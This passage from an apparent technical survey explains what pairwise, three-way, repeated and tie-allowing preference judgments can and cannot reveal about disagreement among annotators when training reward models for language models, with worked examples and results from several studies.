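Gautier and Kitamura don't assume a logistic curve and instead treat the noise as one more random weight, but they need features that range over all possible values, not bounded or discrete ones. They also point out that the data can contradict the assumption that all the weights are on one side of a plane. If the assumption holds, f₋ must add up to one half on that side. If many people have opposite weights, the total is less than one half on either side of any plane.

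Waiting time could play the part of price for a chatbot. Suppose a developer delays the longer of two answers by enough to cost everyone two points. With a difference of 100 words, the population split 60 to 40 then chooses the longer answer with probability

0.6·σ(1 − 2) + 0.4·σ(−1 − 2) = 18.0%.

The population in which 20% like length and 80% don't care chooses it 14.9% of the time. This gap would reach two standard errors with about 600 comparisons, fewer than half the number needed with the three-way choice. Chidambaram and colleagues' claim that pairwise comparisons are "fundamentally insufficient" for learning diverse preferences is true only without an assumption like this one. However, few preference datasets contain a feature that everyone dislikes and that varies widely.

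Some models include a feature that everyone weights equally. In an ideal-point model, each person has a favourite point, such as a preferred length, and chooses the response closer to it. A choice between 100 and 300 words shows whether someone's preferred length is below or above 200. If 30% of people choose the shorter response in that comparison, and 50% choose the shorter one when the lengths are 200 and 400 words, then 20% of people prefer a length between 200 and 300 words. *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries* proves that one answer per person is enough to recover the distribution in this way when there is one dimension and no noise. Opposite tastes don't cancel here because the utility of a response at y for someone whose favourite point is u is −(u − y)² = −u² + 2uy − y², and the weight on y² is −1 for everyone. With more than one dimension and a limited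 set of items, the distribution is generally not identifiable.

Another option is to restrict the shape of the distribution. Suppose the weight on length follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Its third moment is then m³ + 3ms². We can learn both this moment and m from pairwise choices, so we can solve for s unless m is zero. This value of s depends on assuming a normal distribution, and a different shape would give a different answer.

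Bajari and colleagues describe a weaker assumption, that a person's weights on different features are statistically independent. The average of β₁β₂² is an odd moment, so pairwise choices identify it. Under independence, it equals E[β₁] · E[β₂²], and dividing by E[β₁] gives E[β₂²], the missing even moment. This requires at least two features, and it fails if all the weights are symmetric around zero, since every odd moment is then zero. Independence is a doubtful assumption for annotators, because people who like long answers may well like detailed ones too.

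### Correlated scores

Features can be hard to choose, so another approach models the scores themselves. In the correlated probit model, the utilities of n responses vary across people according to a joint normal distribution with means μ and covariance matrix Σ. A positive covariance between two responses means that people who like one tend to like the other. If v_ij is the variance of the difference between the utilities of responses i and j, then

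P(i beats j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √v_ij).

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that with three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of μ and Σ give the same pairwise probabilities, even after the constant and the unit of the scores are fixed. For example, if all the means are equal, every pair splits evenly whatever Σ is. More generally, each pair's probability determines only the ratio of the gap between the two means to the standard deviation of the score difference, and there are more unknowns than ratios. With three responses, there are two independent gaps and three variances. Fixing the unit removes one of these five unknowns, leaving four to determine from three probabilities.

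Suppose the sky responses A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with independent noise of variance 1. A then beats B 76% of the time, B beats C 76% of the time, and A beats C 92% of the time. Means of 3, 2 and 0 give exactly the same probabilities if the utility differences have variances of 2 for A and B, 8 for B and C, and 4.5 for A and C. In this model, pairwise comparisons therefore don't even determine whether the average gap from B to C equals the average gap from A to B or is twice as large.

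Three-way choices do reflect the correlations between utilities. Suppose the utilities of responses A, B and C have equal means and variances, so that every pair splits 50 to 50. If the utilities are independent, each response is the favourite of a third of people. But if A and B are paraphrases whose utilities have a correlation of 0.9, and C is independent of both, C is the favourite of 45% of people.

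Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that rankings of three responses determine μ and Σ. A developer can calculate the probability of each ranking from best-of-three and pairwise choices, using the subtraction from the two-population example. The pairwise choices matter when there are only three responses, because best-of-three choices alone provide only two free probabilities for four unknowns.

Their proof is geometric. Since only differences in utility affect choices, we can represent each person's preferences over three responses by a point in a plane. For each pair of responses, a line through the origin separates people who prefer one from people who prefer the other. The three lines divide the plane into six slices, one for each ranking. The people form an elliptical cloud of points. Stretching the plane until the cloud is round changes the angles between the lines but not the share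 of people in each slice. Then each pairwise probability gives the distance from the centre of the cloud to one line, and the shares in the slices give the angles between the lines. Comparing these angles with the original ones shows how much the plane was stretched and in which direction, which gives the shape of the original cloud. For more than three responses, the researchers combine overlapping triples. The variance of the difference in utility between A and B must be the same in any two triples that contain both, so the researchers can put those triples on the same scale.

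They also show how many rankings are sufficient to estimate every mean and covariance to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

N ≥ C · n² · ε^(−2) · γ^(−24) · log(n/δ) · log⁶(n/(γε)).

Here C is a constant, and γ is a lower limit on the share of people with any given ranking of any three responses. There are six possible rankings, so γ is at most 1/6 and γ^(−24) is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸, which makes the formula too large to help decide how many rankings to collect. It does show that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of rankings needs to grow only with the square of the number of responses, even though the number of possible triples grows with the cube. The researchers also prove a lower limit that depends on n and ε in the same way, which holds because every pair of responses has to appear in enough of the triples.

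In their experiments, the models were given a person's ranking of four items and predicted which of two other items that person would prefer. The table gives the median accuracy of three models. The first has one score per item, and the other two allow correlations.

| Data | Single score | Correlated, trained on pairs | Correlated, trained on best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal means, correlations of 1 or −1 | 50% | 50% | 79% |
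| Simulated, random means and covariances | 63% | 68% | 71% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Netflix films with at least 150,000 ratings | 61% | 56% | 61% |
| Sushi, with every person ranking every item | 66% | 65% | 68% |

The simulations match the theory, but the real data give less reason to collect three-way choices, since the correlated model was at best slightly more accurate than a single score. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute this to large differences in average popularity. The clearest practical lesson is that training a correlated model on pairs can be worse than ignoring correlations, as it was in all three real datasets in the table (middle column). In the simulations, training this way produced correlations that didn't exist, and the results depended on the random starting values.

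Correlations matter more when someone will choose from several options. Under the single-score model, the best menu of two kinds of sushi was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which tend to appeal to the same people. Under the best-of-three model, it was ordinary tuna and sea urchin, which many people love and many hate. More people found their favourite on the second menu. A similar problem arises when a chatbot offers users two drafts.

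### Mixtures of two groups

One positive result seems to contradict all this. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, study a population with two types of people, each following its own Bradley–Terry model. If a share p of people have strengths a_i and the rest have strengths b_i, where a strength is e raised to the power of a score, then

P(i beats j) = p · a_i / (a_i + a_j) + (1 − p) · b_i / (b_i + b_j).

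There is a proof that with five or more items, anonymous pairwise choices generically identify p and both sets of strengths, apart from which group we call the first. Earlier proofs for similar models needed more data, such as several comparisons from the same person or choices among three items.

Five is the smallest number of items that could work. After fixing one strength in each group, n items have 2(n − 1) unknown strengths, plus p. Four items give seven unknowns and six pairwise probabilities, whereas five items give nine unknowns and ten probabilities. But having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, because these equations are not linear. Zhang and colleagues use algebraic geometry to show that if one suitable example has a unique solution, so do almost all others. They then check an example with computer algebra software.

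The theorem is consistent with the proof about β and −β because it holds only generically, which allows exceptions that have measure zero among all possible mixtures. Mixtures of two Bradley–Terry models with exactly opposite scores are such exceptions. They include a population divided between people with opposite weights and the 60 to 40 split over length, where the groups differ in size but still have opposite scores.

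The two results also start from different assumptions. Zhang and colleagues assume exactly two types of people, while Chidambaram and colleagues allow any distribution of weights. Continuous distributions commonly include people with opposite weights. If the weight on length follows a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1, about 32% of people belong to matched pairs with opposite weights.

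Whether a developer can use the theorem therefore depends on how plausible it is that there are only two types. Five responses give ten probabilities, only one more than the number of unknowns, so the data offer little chance of detecting a third type. A model with three types would have 14 unknowns, too many for ten probabilities to determine. A mixture close to one of the exceptions is identifiable in principle but very hard to estimate. Typical preference datasets also have only two responses per prompt, not the five that the theorem requires. To apply the theorem to them, a developer would have to assume that each type has one reward function for all prompts.

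### An experiment with two and three options

Chidambaram and colleagues tested whether a third option helps in training language models. They used 990 short phrases about personality, such as "act wild and crazy", each scored −1, 0 or 1 on one of five traits. They simulated users who each had one of three personalities. The first likes openness and extraversion and dislikes neuroticism, the second has exactly the opposite preferences, and the third likes conscientiousness and agreeableness. The first two each made up 30% of users, and the third 40%. Each user made one choice from either two or three phrases.

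The researchers trained Mistral 7B, an openly available language model, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on choices without a separate reward model. Their version alternates between estimating each user's type and training one language model per type. They tested each personality on the model that suited it best, and the table gives the share of test choices that model predicted correctly.

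| Training method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate models, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Separate models, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The first row is what the theory predicts for pairs. The choices of the first two personalities cancel, so the only consistent pattern in the pooled data comes from the third. Adding a third option raised accuracy for the first two personalities but lowered it slightly for the third personality. It also improved the margin by which each model favoured the chosen phrase over the rejected one for all three personalities.

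The improvement is small compared with the gap that remains. Even with three options, the models for the first two personalities scored roughly 18 points or more below those trained with the true types. The paper reports no standard errors, but its settings list 256 evaluation examples. If each accuracy is based on that many, its standard error is about three percentage points, so the 3.4-point improvement for the second personality could easily be due to chance.

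The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of identifiability either. A choice among three phrases contains more information than a choice between two, so it might improve training even in a population without opposing groups. A control experiment could give the two-option method more users, since the theory predicts that more pairs would not help separate the first two personalities. The trait scores are also whole numbers, so the experiment doesn't meet the theorem's condition that features vary continuously.

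### How reliable three-way choices are

The studies above provide little evidence about whether people can make three-way choices reliably. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users who followed the assumed formula exactly. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used real preferences but constructed the three-way choices from existing ratings and rankings. Neither team asked people to read three chatbot responses and pick the best, or measured how often they would give the same answer again.

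Three responses of equal length take about one and a half times as long to read as two. People may also skim the third response or compare only the two that stand out. These shortcuts could easily distort estimates of disagreement. In the population split 60 to 40 over length, people choose the long answer over two short ones 40.8% of the time. If they picked at random in one out of ten three-way choices, that rate would fall to 40.0%. A developer who knew that the weights were 1, 0 or −1 but assumed that people made every choice carefully would then estimate that 29% of people dislike length, when the true figure is 40%.

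A developer could measure this directly by giving some annotators the same three responses twice, in different orders. Existing rankings, such as those from InstructGPT's contractors, could also be useful without any new labelling because they contain three-way choices as well as pairs. Splitting each ranking into separate pairs discards the information about which preferences occur together, so the rankings are worth keeping intact.

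## What repeated judgments, ties and abstentions reveal

Suppose annotators split 50–50 over two responses. They may be unsure, so each could pick either response on a given day. They may be divided, with half firmly preferring each response. Or they may be indifferent and choose only because the form requires an answer. A developer might want to give divided users different responses, but could give indifferent users either one. Three-way choices provide some information about differences between people, but two simpler changes to data collection are to ask the same person again and to let people decline to choose.

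### Unsure, divided or indifferent

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe each pair of responses with three numbers. On any occasion, an annotator's true reaction to A and B is +1 if they prefer A, −1 if they prefer B, and 0 if they have no strict preference. A reaction of 0 can mean a tie, a refusal or an inability to compare the two. Each annotator has a stable type z, which includes their values and the way they read the task. Let m(z) be the average reaction of people of type z, and a(z) the share of their reactions that are 0. The three numbers are:

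- the average direction, μ = E[m(z)];
- persistent disagreement, τ = Var(m(z));
- the share with no strict preference, α = E[a(z)].

Here Var is the variance across the population. If the form forces a choice and people whose reaction is 0 toss a fair coin, A wins with probability (1 + μ)/2. This formula contains neither τ nor α, so forced choices from anonymous annotators determine only μ. The table shows three populations that each produce a 50–50 split.

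| Annotators | μ | τ | α | Same answer when asked twice | Answer "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Divided | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

The ambiguity isn't limited to even splits. For a given μ, the possible values of α and τ are those that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

The first limit holds because reactions of 0 add nothing to μ. The second holds because m² ≤ |m| ≤ 1 − a, so the average of m² is at most 1 − α, and subtracting μ² from that average gives τ. Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within these limits is possible. In the sky example, A beats B 73.1% of the time, so μ is 0.46. As many as 54% of reactions could be 0, and τ could be anything from 0 to 0.79.

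### What a second answer adds

Suppose each annotator judges the same pair twice, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be the two answers, coded as +1 for A and −1 for B. If the answers are independent once we know the person's type, then E[Y₁Y₂ | z] = m(z)². Averaging over types and subtracting μ² gives

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[m(z)²] − μ² = Var(m(z)) = τ.

We can therefore calculate persistent disagreement from the covariance between repeated answers or, equivalently, from two rates of disagreement. Two people disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, and one person disagrees with their own earlier answer with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2. The difference is τ/2. For example, if two people disagree half the time and one person changes their answer 20% of the time, τ is 0.6.

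If the developer already knows μ from ordinary comparisons, 100 people who each answer twice are enough to estimate this τ with a typical error of about 0.08. But τ is only a variance, so different populations can have the same τ. A τ of 0.6 could mean that 30% of people always choose A, 30% always choose B and 40% choose at random, or that half choose A 89% of the time and the other half choose it 11% of the time. The developer would need more than two answers per person to tell these populations apart.

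Repeats also don't separate unsure people from indifferent ones, since both give unrelated answers each time. The developer can separate them by adding a "no preference" button. The share of people who press it is α, and the share choosing A minus the share choosing B is μ. With both repeats and the button, the developer can identify all three numbers.

Saravanan and colleagues tested this with simulated annotators and three kinds of pair that had the same win rates but differed in τ and α. Using 512 forced choices per pair, a rule identified the kind of pair little better than guessing. Adding repeats helped it recognise persistent disagreement, and adding the button helped it recognise a lack of preference, but it needed both to separate all three kinds reliably. Because the simulated annotators followed the model exactly, the experiment checks the mathematics but doesn't test the assumptions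 about people.

### Whether repeats are independent

One of those assumptions is that the second answer doesn't depend on the first. People who remember their first answer may repeat it. If everyone is unsure and 30% of people repeat their first answer from memory, the covariance is 0.3, and the developer will wrongly conclude that people persistently disagree.

Waiting longer between the two judgments reduces this problem. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. This suggests that three days is long enough for many answers to change, but we can't calculate τ from the 68% alone. If one response is plainly better, people will choose it twice even though nobody disagrees about it. To calculate τ, the developer would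 also need to know how other people judged the same pairs.

If the gap between repeated judgments is too long, people's standards may change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters could choose a winner, declare a tie or say that both responses were bad. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17% and rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Among the same voters judging the same two models, it rose by 2.3 points a month. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that chose a winner showed no trend.

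People wrote new prompts each time, so these votes are not exact repeats. They suggest that a long gap distorts α more than μ, at least if "both are bad" counts as no preference. Individual voters could still have changed their minds in opposite directions without changing each model's overall share. Whether disagreement is persistent therefore depends on the length of time considered, since a preference that lasts three days may not last a year.

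### Whether forced answers are coin flips

The model also assumes that people without a preference choose at random when they have to answer. Suppose half of all annotators have no preference between a long response and a short one, and the rest are evenly divided. If those without a preference pick the long response 80% of the time because it looks more thorough, it wins 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 65% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model would then give the long response a score 0.62 higher than the short one, even though the annotators who have a preference are evenly divided.

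In general, if people without a preference pick A with probability λ, A wins with probability

(1 + μ + (2λ − 1)α) / 2.

Saravanan and colleagues show that when λ is unknown, forced choices don't even determine μ. Randomising the display order doesn't remove a preference for length.

Habits can also make indifference look like firm disagreement in repeated judgments, as when some indifferent people always pick the longer response and others always pick the shorter one. The covariance formula holds only if indifferent people choose at random, independently, each time.

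A "no preference" button avoids these problems if people press it exactly when they have no preference, but they seem to differ in how readily they press it. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), human annotators compared 120 pairs of answers and could declare a tie. Among the five annotators kept in the analysis, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a decisive choice. When two annotators both picked a side, they agreed fairly well. Some of α may therefore reflect how large a difference people need to see before they choose. A developer can check this by offering each person the button twice. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the covariance between a person's two decisions to press it equals the variance in people's tendency to press it, again assuming independent repeats.

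### Models with ties

Statisticians have included ties in comparison models since the 1960s. In the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, an annotator perceives the gap between two scores with logistic noise and declares a tie if the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold η. Let d be the true gap, a and b the strengths e^(u_A) and e^(u_B), and θ = e^η. Then

P(A wins) = σ(d − η) = a / (a + θb),

P(B wins) = σ(−d − η) = b / (b + θa),

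P(tie) = (θ² − 1)ab / [(a + θb)(b + θa)].

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 starts from Luce's choice axiom, so the odds of A winning rather than B must be a to b. It then makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning:

P(A wins) : P(B wins) : P(tie) = a : b : ν√(ab).

The parameter ν sets how common ties are. Each model reduces to Bradley–Terry when its parameter makes ties impossible (θ = 1 or ν = 0). The table uses θ = 2 and ν = 1, so equally good responses tie a third of the time in either model.

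| Score gap | Rao–Kupper: A wins, tie, B wins | Davidson: A wins, tie, B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 1 | 58%, 27%, 16% | 51%, 31%, 19% |
| 2 | 79%, 15%, 6% | 67%, 24%, 9% |

We can't determine which model is right from a single pair, because each model has two parameters to fit two free probabilities. Comparing all three pairs among three responses gives six free probabilities for three parameters, so the models become testable. As the table shows, ties become rare faster under Rao–Kupper as the gap between two responses grows.

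The difference matters if a developer discards ties. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) explains that under Davidson's model, the remaining choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the score gaps are still right. Under Rao–Kupper, the gaps would appear to be 1.31 and 2.52 instead of 1 and 2. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes how some chatbot rankings have counted a tie as half a win for each side. If Davidson's model is true, this shrinks the two gaps to 0.66 and 1.31. Forcing people to choose has the same effect if those who would have declared a tie pick either side with equal probability.

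*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies both models to DPO, which trains a language model directly on choices. Adding near-ties to the data as ordinary wins and losses made translations and summaries worse, but treating them as ties under either model did not. The researchers selected the near-ties with automatic scores, so the experiment doesn't test whether either model describes when people declare a tie.

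Under both formulas, a tie is evidence that two scores are close. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) questions this for chatbot rankings, because draws were 1.37 times as likely on very easy prompts and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones. A tie may still mean that the two responses are equally good, as when both chatbots correctly name the capital of France, but it doesn't show that the chatbots are equally good in general.

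A "both are bad" vote gives information about the level of quality, which ordinary comparisons don't. If voters reject both responses whenever the better one falls below some standard, the frequency of these votes shows how the responses compare with that standard. The votes don't completely determine the level, because adding the same constant to both scores and to the standard changes none of them. If voters become harsher, as they did on Chatbot Arena, an unchanged model will appear to get worse.

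### Conflict within one person

An annotator may be unable to choose because two things they care about conflict, or because they don't care about either option. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call the first state conflict and the second indifference. Their example of conflict is a runaway trolley that will hit either 1,000 strangers or the annotator's mother. The annotator wants to save as many people as possible and also wants to protect their family, and may have no way to decide between the two. If the trolley will instead hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, the annotator may be indifferent because neither matters to them.

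A score model represents both indifference and conflict as a small gap between two scores. An annotator might be indifferent between two paraphrases of a chatbot's answer, but conflicted between a blunt medical answer and a comforting but vague one. The developer can choose either paraphrase without harm. With the medical answers, each choice gives up something the annotator cares about, and a third answer that is both honest and kind would be much better. A single "no preference" button doesn't distinguish these cases, but separate buttons for "no real difference" and "I can't decide" could.

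Flanigan and Si model a person as having several priorities, each with its own ranking of the possible outcomes. They simulated people who had to choose even when their priorities conflicted, for example by always following one priority, leaning to one side or choosing at random. Learning from these forced answers was much less accurate by some measures and slightly less accurate by others. Letting the simulated people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed, even when the same report could mean either conflict or indifference. Someone who always settles conflicts by the same priority would answer a repeated question the same way every time, and so would look certain despite the conflict.

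### Priorities about a whole rule

Some preferences concern a system's behaviour as a whole. Suppose one annotator wants a chatbot to write about equally many female and male engineers in its stories, and another doesn't care. Neither would have a preference between a story about a woman and an equally good one about a man. They would give the same answers to every such comparison, including repeats, and both would press a "no preference" button if offered one. But only the first annotator would object if the chatbot always wrote about men.

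Flanigan and Si call such priorities inseparable, because what they imply for one case depends on what happens in others. They prove that the most strongly inseparable priorities cannot be detected from comparisons of single cases, even if the researcher knows that such priorities might exist. Less strongly inseparable ones can affect people's answers, but a standard model will misrepresent them. For example, an annotator who assumes that chatbots usually write about men might choose the woman each time, and the fitted model would imply that the annotator wants every engineer to be a woman.

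Flanigan and Si's examples involve simple decision rules, such as how to allocate resources, but the argument applies to any system that people judge one output at a time. They propose asking people to state their priorities and using those to interpret their comparisons. A developer could also ask annotators to compare two batches of twenty stories. This would reveal a preference for balance within a batch, although the batches would take much longer to read.

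### Strength of preference and response time

Comparisons also provide more information when people report how strongly they prefer the response they choose. In the experiment with a three-day gap, people could answer "slightly better" or "much better". The "slightly better" answers were less consistent, and the researchers used only the "much better" answers to test their models.

People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, so response time can also indicate preference strength. But it also depends on the annotator and the length of the texts. ResponseRank, developed by Kaufmann and colleagues, therefore compares times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one annotator. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger score gaps. In tests with simulated choices and times,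 it matched the accuracy of the Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data.

For text, Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement between annotators to measure preference strength. In a 50–50 split, this wouldn't distinguish indifference from firm disagreement, because agreement is equally low in both cases. Response times could help, since people with firm preferences should answer quickly and indifferent people slowly. But someone torn between honesty and kindness may also answer slowly, despite caring a great deal about both.

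### When the majority and the average disagree

Strength matters most when a developer wants to maximise average utility, meaning the average score that people give a response. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by 1 point and 30% prefer B by 4. A wins

0.7·σ(1) + 0.3·σ(−4) = 0.512 + 0.005 = 51.7%

of comparisons. The average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so B has the higher average utility even though A wins more often.

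This happens because the logistic curve flattens. People who prefer B by 4 points already choose it 98% of the time, so a stronger preference would hardly change their votes. If they preferred B by 10 points, A would still win 51.2% of comparisons, but B's lead in average utility would grow to 2.3.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that no method can avoid this problem if each person makes only one comparison. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β is the same for everyone. Their proof uses a small minority with strong preferences. Suppose β = 5 and about 20% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the remaining 80% give it 0 and every other response 0.1.

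Every pair of responses then splits 50–50. When a pair includes the special response, the minority almost always chooses it and the majority leans slightly against it, so the two effects cancel. Everyone is indifferent between any two ordinary responses. The special response has an average utility of about 0.20 and the others 0.08, but the data would be the same if a different response were the special one. With many responses, a developer can only guess, and will usually get about 40% of the best possible average utility.

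For any β, the worst-case ratio between the best average utility and what a method can guarantee is at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10. Nash learning achieves this ratio. Standard reward modelling can do worse. Collecting several comparisons from each person doesn't remove the limit for either method, because neither uses the fact that certain answers came from the same person.

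### How many repeats are enough

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask what repeats could add. If one person chooses A over B with probability p, their utility gap is log(p / (1 − p)), measured in units where β = 1. We need the average of this quantity over people, but one comparison per person gives only the average of p. The link between the two is a series. Since −log(1 − p) is the sum of p^k / k over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and −log p is the same sum with 1 − p in place of p,

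log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ_k [p^k − (1 − p)^k] / k.

The term p^k is the probability that the person chooses A in each of the first k comparisons, and (1 − p)^k is the probability that they choose B each time. We can estimate both by counting how many people give k identical answers in a row. With d answers per person, we can estimate the first d terms without knowing any individual's p.

We can also use all d answers with a simple formula. A person who chooses A in W of their d answers gets the value H_W − H_(d−W), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0. Its expected value is exactly the sum of the first d terms. The table shows what the formula would give in the 70–30 example with unlimited people.

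| Answers per person | Estimated average gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.03 |
| 2 | +0.05 |
| 5 | −0.003 |
| 10 | −0.13 |
| 50 | −0.42 |
| 100 | −0.48 |
| *True value* | *−0.50* |

This method gives the wrong sign until each person answers five times. With ten answers each, it would take about 800 people for the estimate of −0.13 to be two standard errors from zero.

Let Δ be the smallest difference in average utility that the developer needs to detect. Because utilities have a limited range, p can't be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, so the missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows. It is therefore enough for the number of repeats to be proportional to log(1/Δ). A more obvious method is to estimate each person's gap by maximum likelihood, cap it at the largest possible value and average the results. Aiyer and Shao show that this method can require a number of repeats proportional to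 1/Δ², because the cap biases the estimates.

They also prove that no method can improve on log(1/Δ) by more than a constant factor. If someone answers d times and chooses A w times, the probability of that sequence is p^w(1 − p)^(d−w), a polynomial in p of degree at most d. The distribution of the data therefore depends only on the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d. Two populations can share all of these averages but have average utility gaps with opposite signs, because log(p / (1 − p)) is not a polynomial. The largest such gap shrinks exponentially with d, so the number of answers needed per person grows as log(1/Δ). Persistent disagreement is the case d = 2, since it depends only on the averages of p and p².

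The constant factor matters in practice, because with gaps as large as 4, halving Δ can require about 38 more repeats by the series method. Aiyer and Shao reduce the average number of repeats by choosing the number at random for each person and giving more weight to the later terms to compensate. In one simulation, the average stayed between 1 and 2.24, although a few people had to answer many more times.

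All their experiments used simulated answers, some based on scores fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. Real repeats would be harder to get. Aiyer and Shao note that 90,000 Arena users had cast about 240,000 votes by January 2024, fewer than three each on average, and these were mostly not repeats of the same comparison. The method depends on independence even more than the estimate of τ does, because it relies on long runs of identical answers. If everyone in the 70–30 example repeated their first answer ten times, the estimate would be +0.10 and A would again appear better.

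### The sign estimator

In *The Sign Estimator* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias keep one comparison per person but assume that people's differences from the average are symmetric. For example, if the gap between A and B is 2 points above average for some people, it is 2 points below average for equally many.

Let t be the average gap and ε a person's deviation from it, so that A wins with probability g(t) = E[σ(t + ε)]. g increases with t, and g(0) = 1/2 because opposite deviations cancel. A therefore wins more than half of comparisons exactly when its average utility is higher.

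Standard training can still get the order wrong under this assumption, because one set of scores has to fit many pairs at once. Aouad and colleagues show that when feature differences are normally distributed, the fitted weights are proportional to an average of people's weights in which those with more predictable choices count for less. For a single pair, how much someone counts depends on p(1 − p), which is 0.197 for someone with a gap of 1 and 0.018 for someone with a gap of 4. The sign estimator avoids this by choosing the scores that predict the most choices correctly, regardless of how confident each prediction is. With unlimited data, it recovers the order of the average utilities but not the size of the gaps between them.

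Aouad and colleagues tested the method on simulated personas based on real users, without imposing symmetry. The sign estimator reduced disagreement with the personas' average preferences from 12% of comparisons under standard training to 8%. It also reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63 to 41 degrees.

The sign estimator doesn't solve the 70–30 example because the deviations, +1.5 for 70% of people and −3.5 for 30%, aren't symmetric. It would choose A. A developer with one comparison per person couldn't check for symmetry in this example, since the win rate would also be 51.7% if everyone preferred A by 0.07. Symmetry is a reasonable assumption for tastes such as length or formality, where people plausibly vary in both directions, but less reasonable for a joke that most people find mildly funny and a few find deeply offensive.

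### Whether people share a unit

To average utilities, we have to measure them on the same scale. Gölz and colleagues and Aiyer and Shao assume one β for everyone, and Aouad and colleagues give everyone's choices the same amount of noise, so a one-point difference in utility means the same level of consistency for each person. But as we saw with the careful and rushed annotators, a larger difference can reflect less noise, so the people who prefer B by 4 points may not care more than the others.

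Suppose the 30% who prefer B have noise a quarter as large as everyone else's. Measured in the majority's units, their preference for B is then only 1 point, and the average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4 in favour of A. They still choose B 98% of the time, so every sequence of repeated answers has the same probability as before. Unlimited repeats therefore determine the average log-odds, but not which response has the higher average utility. The average log-odds equals the average utility gap only if everyone's noise is the same size.

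Aouad and colleagues justify averaging with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Roughly, if individuals and society all follow the standard axioms for choosing between gambles, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling one person's utilities doubles their influence on the sum without changing any of their choices between gambles. Harsanyi's utilities also describe attitudes to risk, and need not match utilities inferred from how consistently someone picks one text over another.

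Another option is to give everyone the same range, from 0 for their worst response to 1 for their best. With only two responses, this amounts to one vote per person, and A wins by 70 to 30. With more responses, a person's influence on the choice between A and B depends on how they rate the other responses.

A developer could also look for an outside measure, such as how long each person would wait for the response they prefer. If people who prefer B would wait 40 seconds and people who prefer A would wait only 10, that would support choosing B. But this assumes that waiting a second is equally hard for everyone, and a nurse on a busy ward may care a lot about the answer and still be unable to wait.

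## Which ambiguities change the trained model

Comparisons of answers to the same prompt can't rule out an extra 5 points on every answer to a physics question. Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a precise test of whether it does.

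### Ambiguity and tolerance

Let f(r) be the unlimited data that a score function r would produce, and let g(r) be whatever the developer wants to compute from the scores, such as a trained language model. If the true scores are r*, a good learning method could end up with any r for which f(r) = f(r*). The ambiguity is harmless if

f(r) = f(r*) always implies g(r) = g(r*).

For a use to tolerate the ambiguity in the scores, every change to the scores that leaves the data the same must also leave the result the same. Skalse and colleagues call the changes that don't affect a use's result its ambiguity tolerance. They also point out that later calculations can't recover lost information, such as the gaps between responses' scores when a developer keeps only their order.

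The test assumes that annotators follow the choice model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies what happens when such a model is wrong, but for learning from observed behaviour rather than from comparisons.

### Training with a KL penalty

After fitting a reward model, developers usually train the language model to get high scores without moving too far from a reference model, which is typically the same language model before this stage. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the trained model writes response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) the probability that the reference model does. Researchers call π a policy. For each prompt, training aims to maximise

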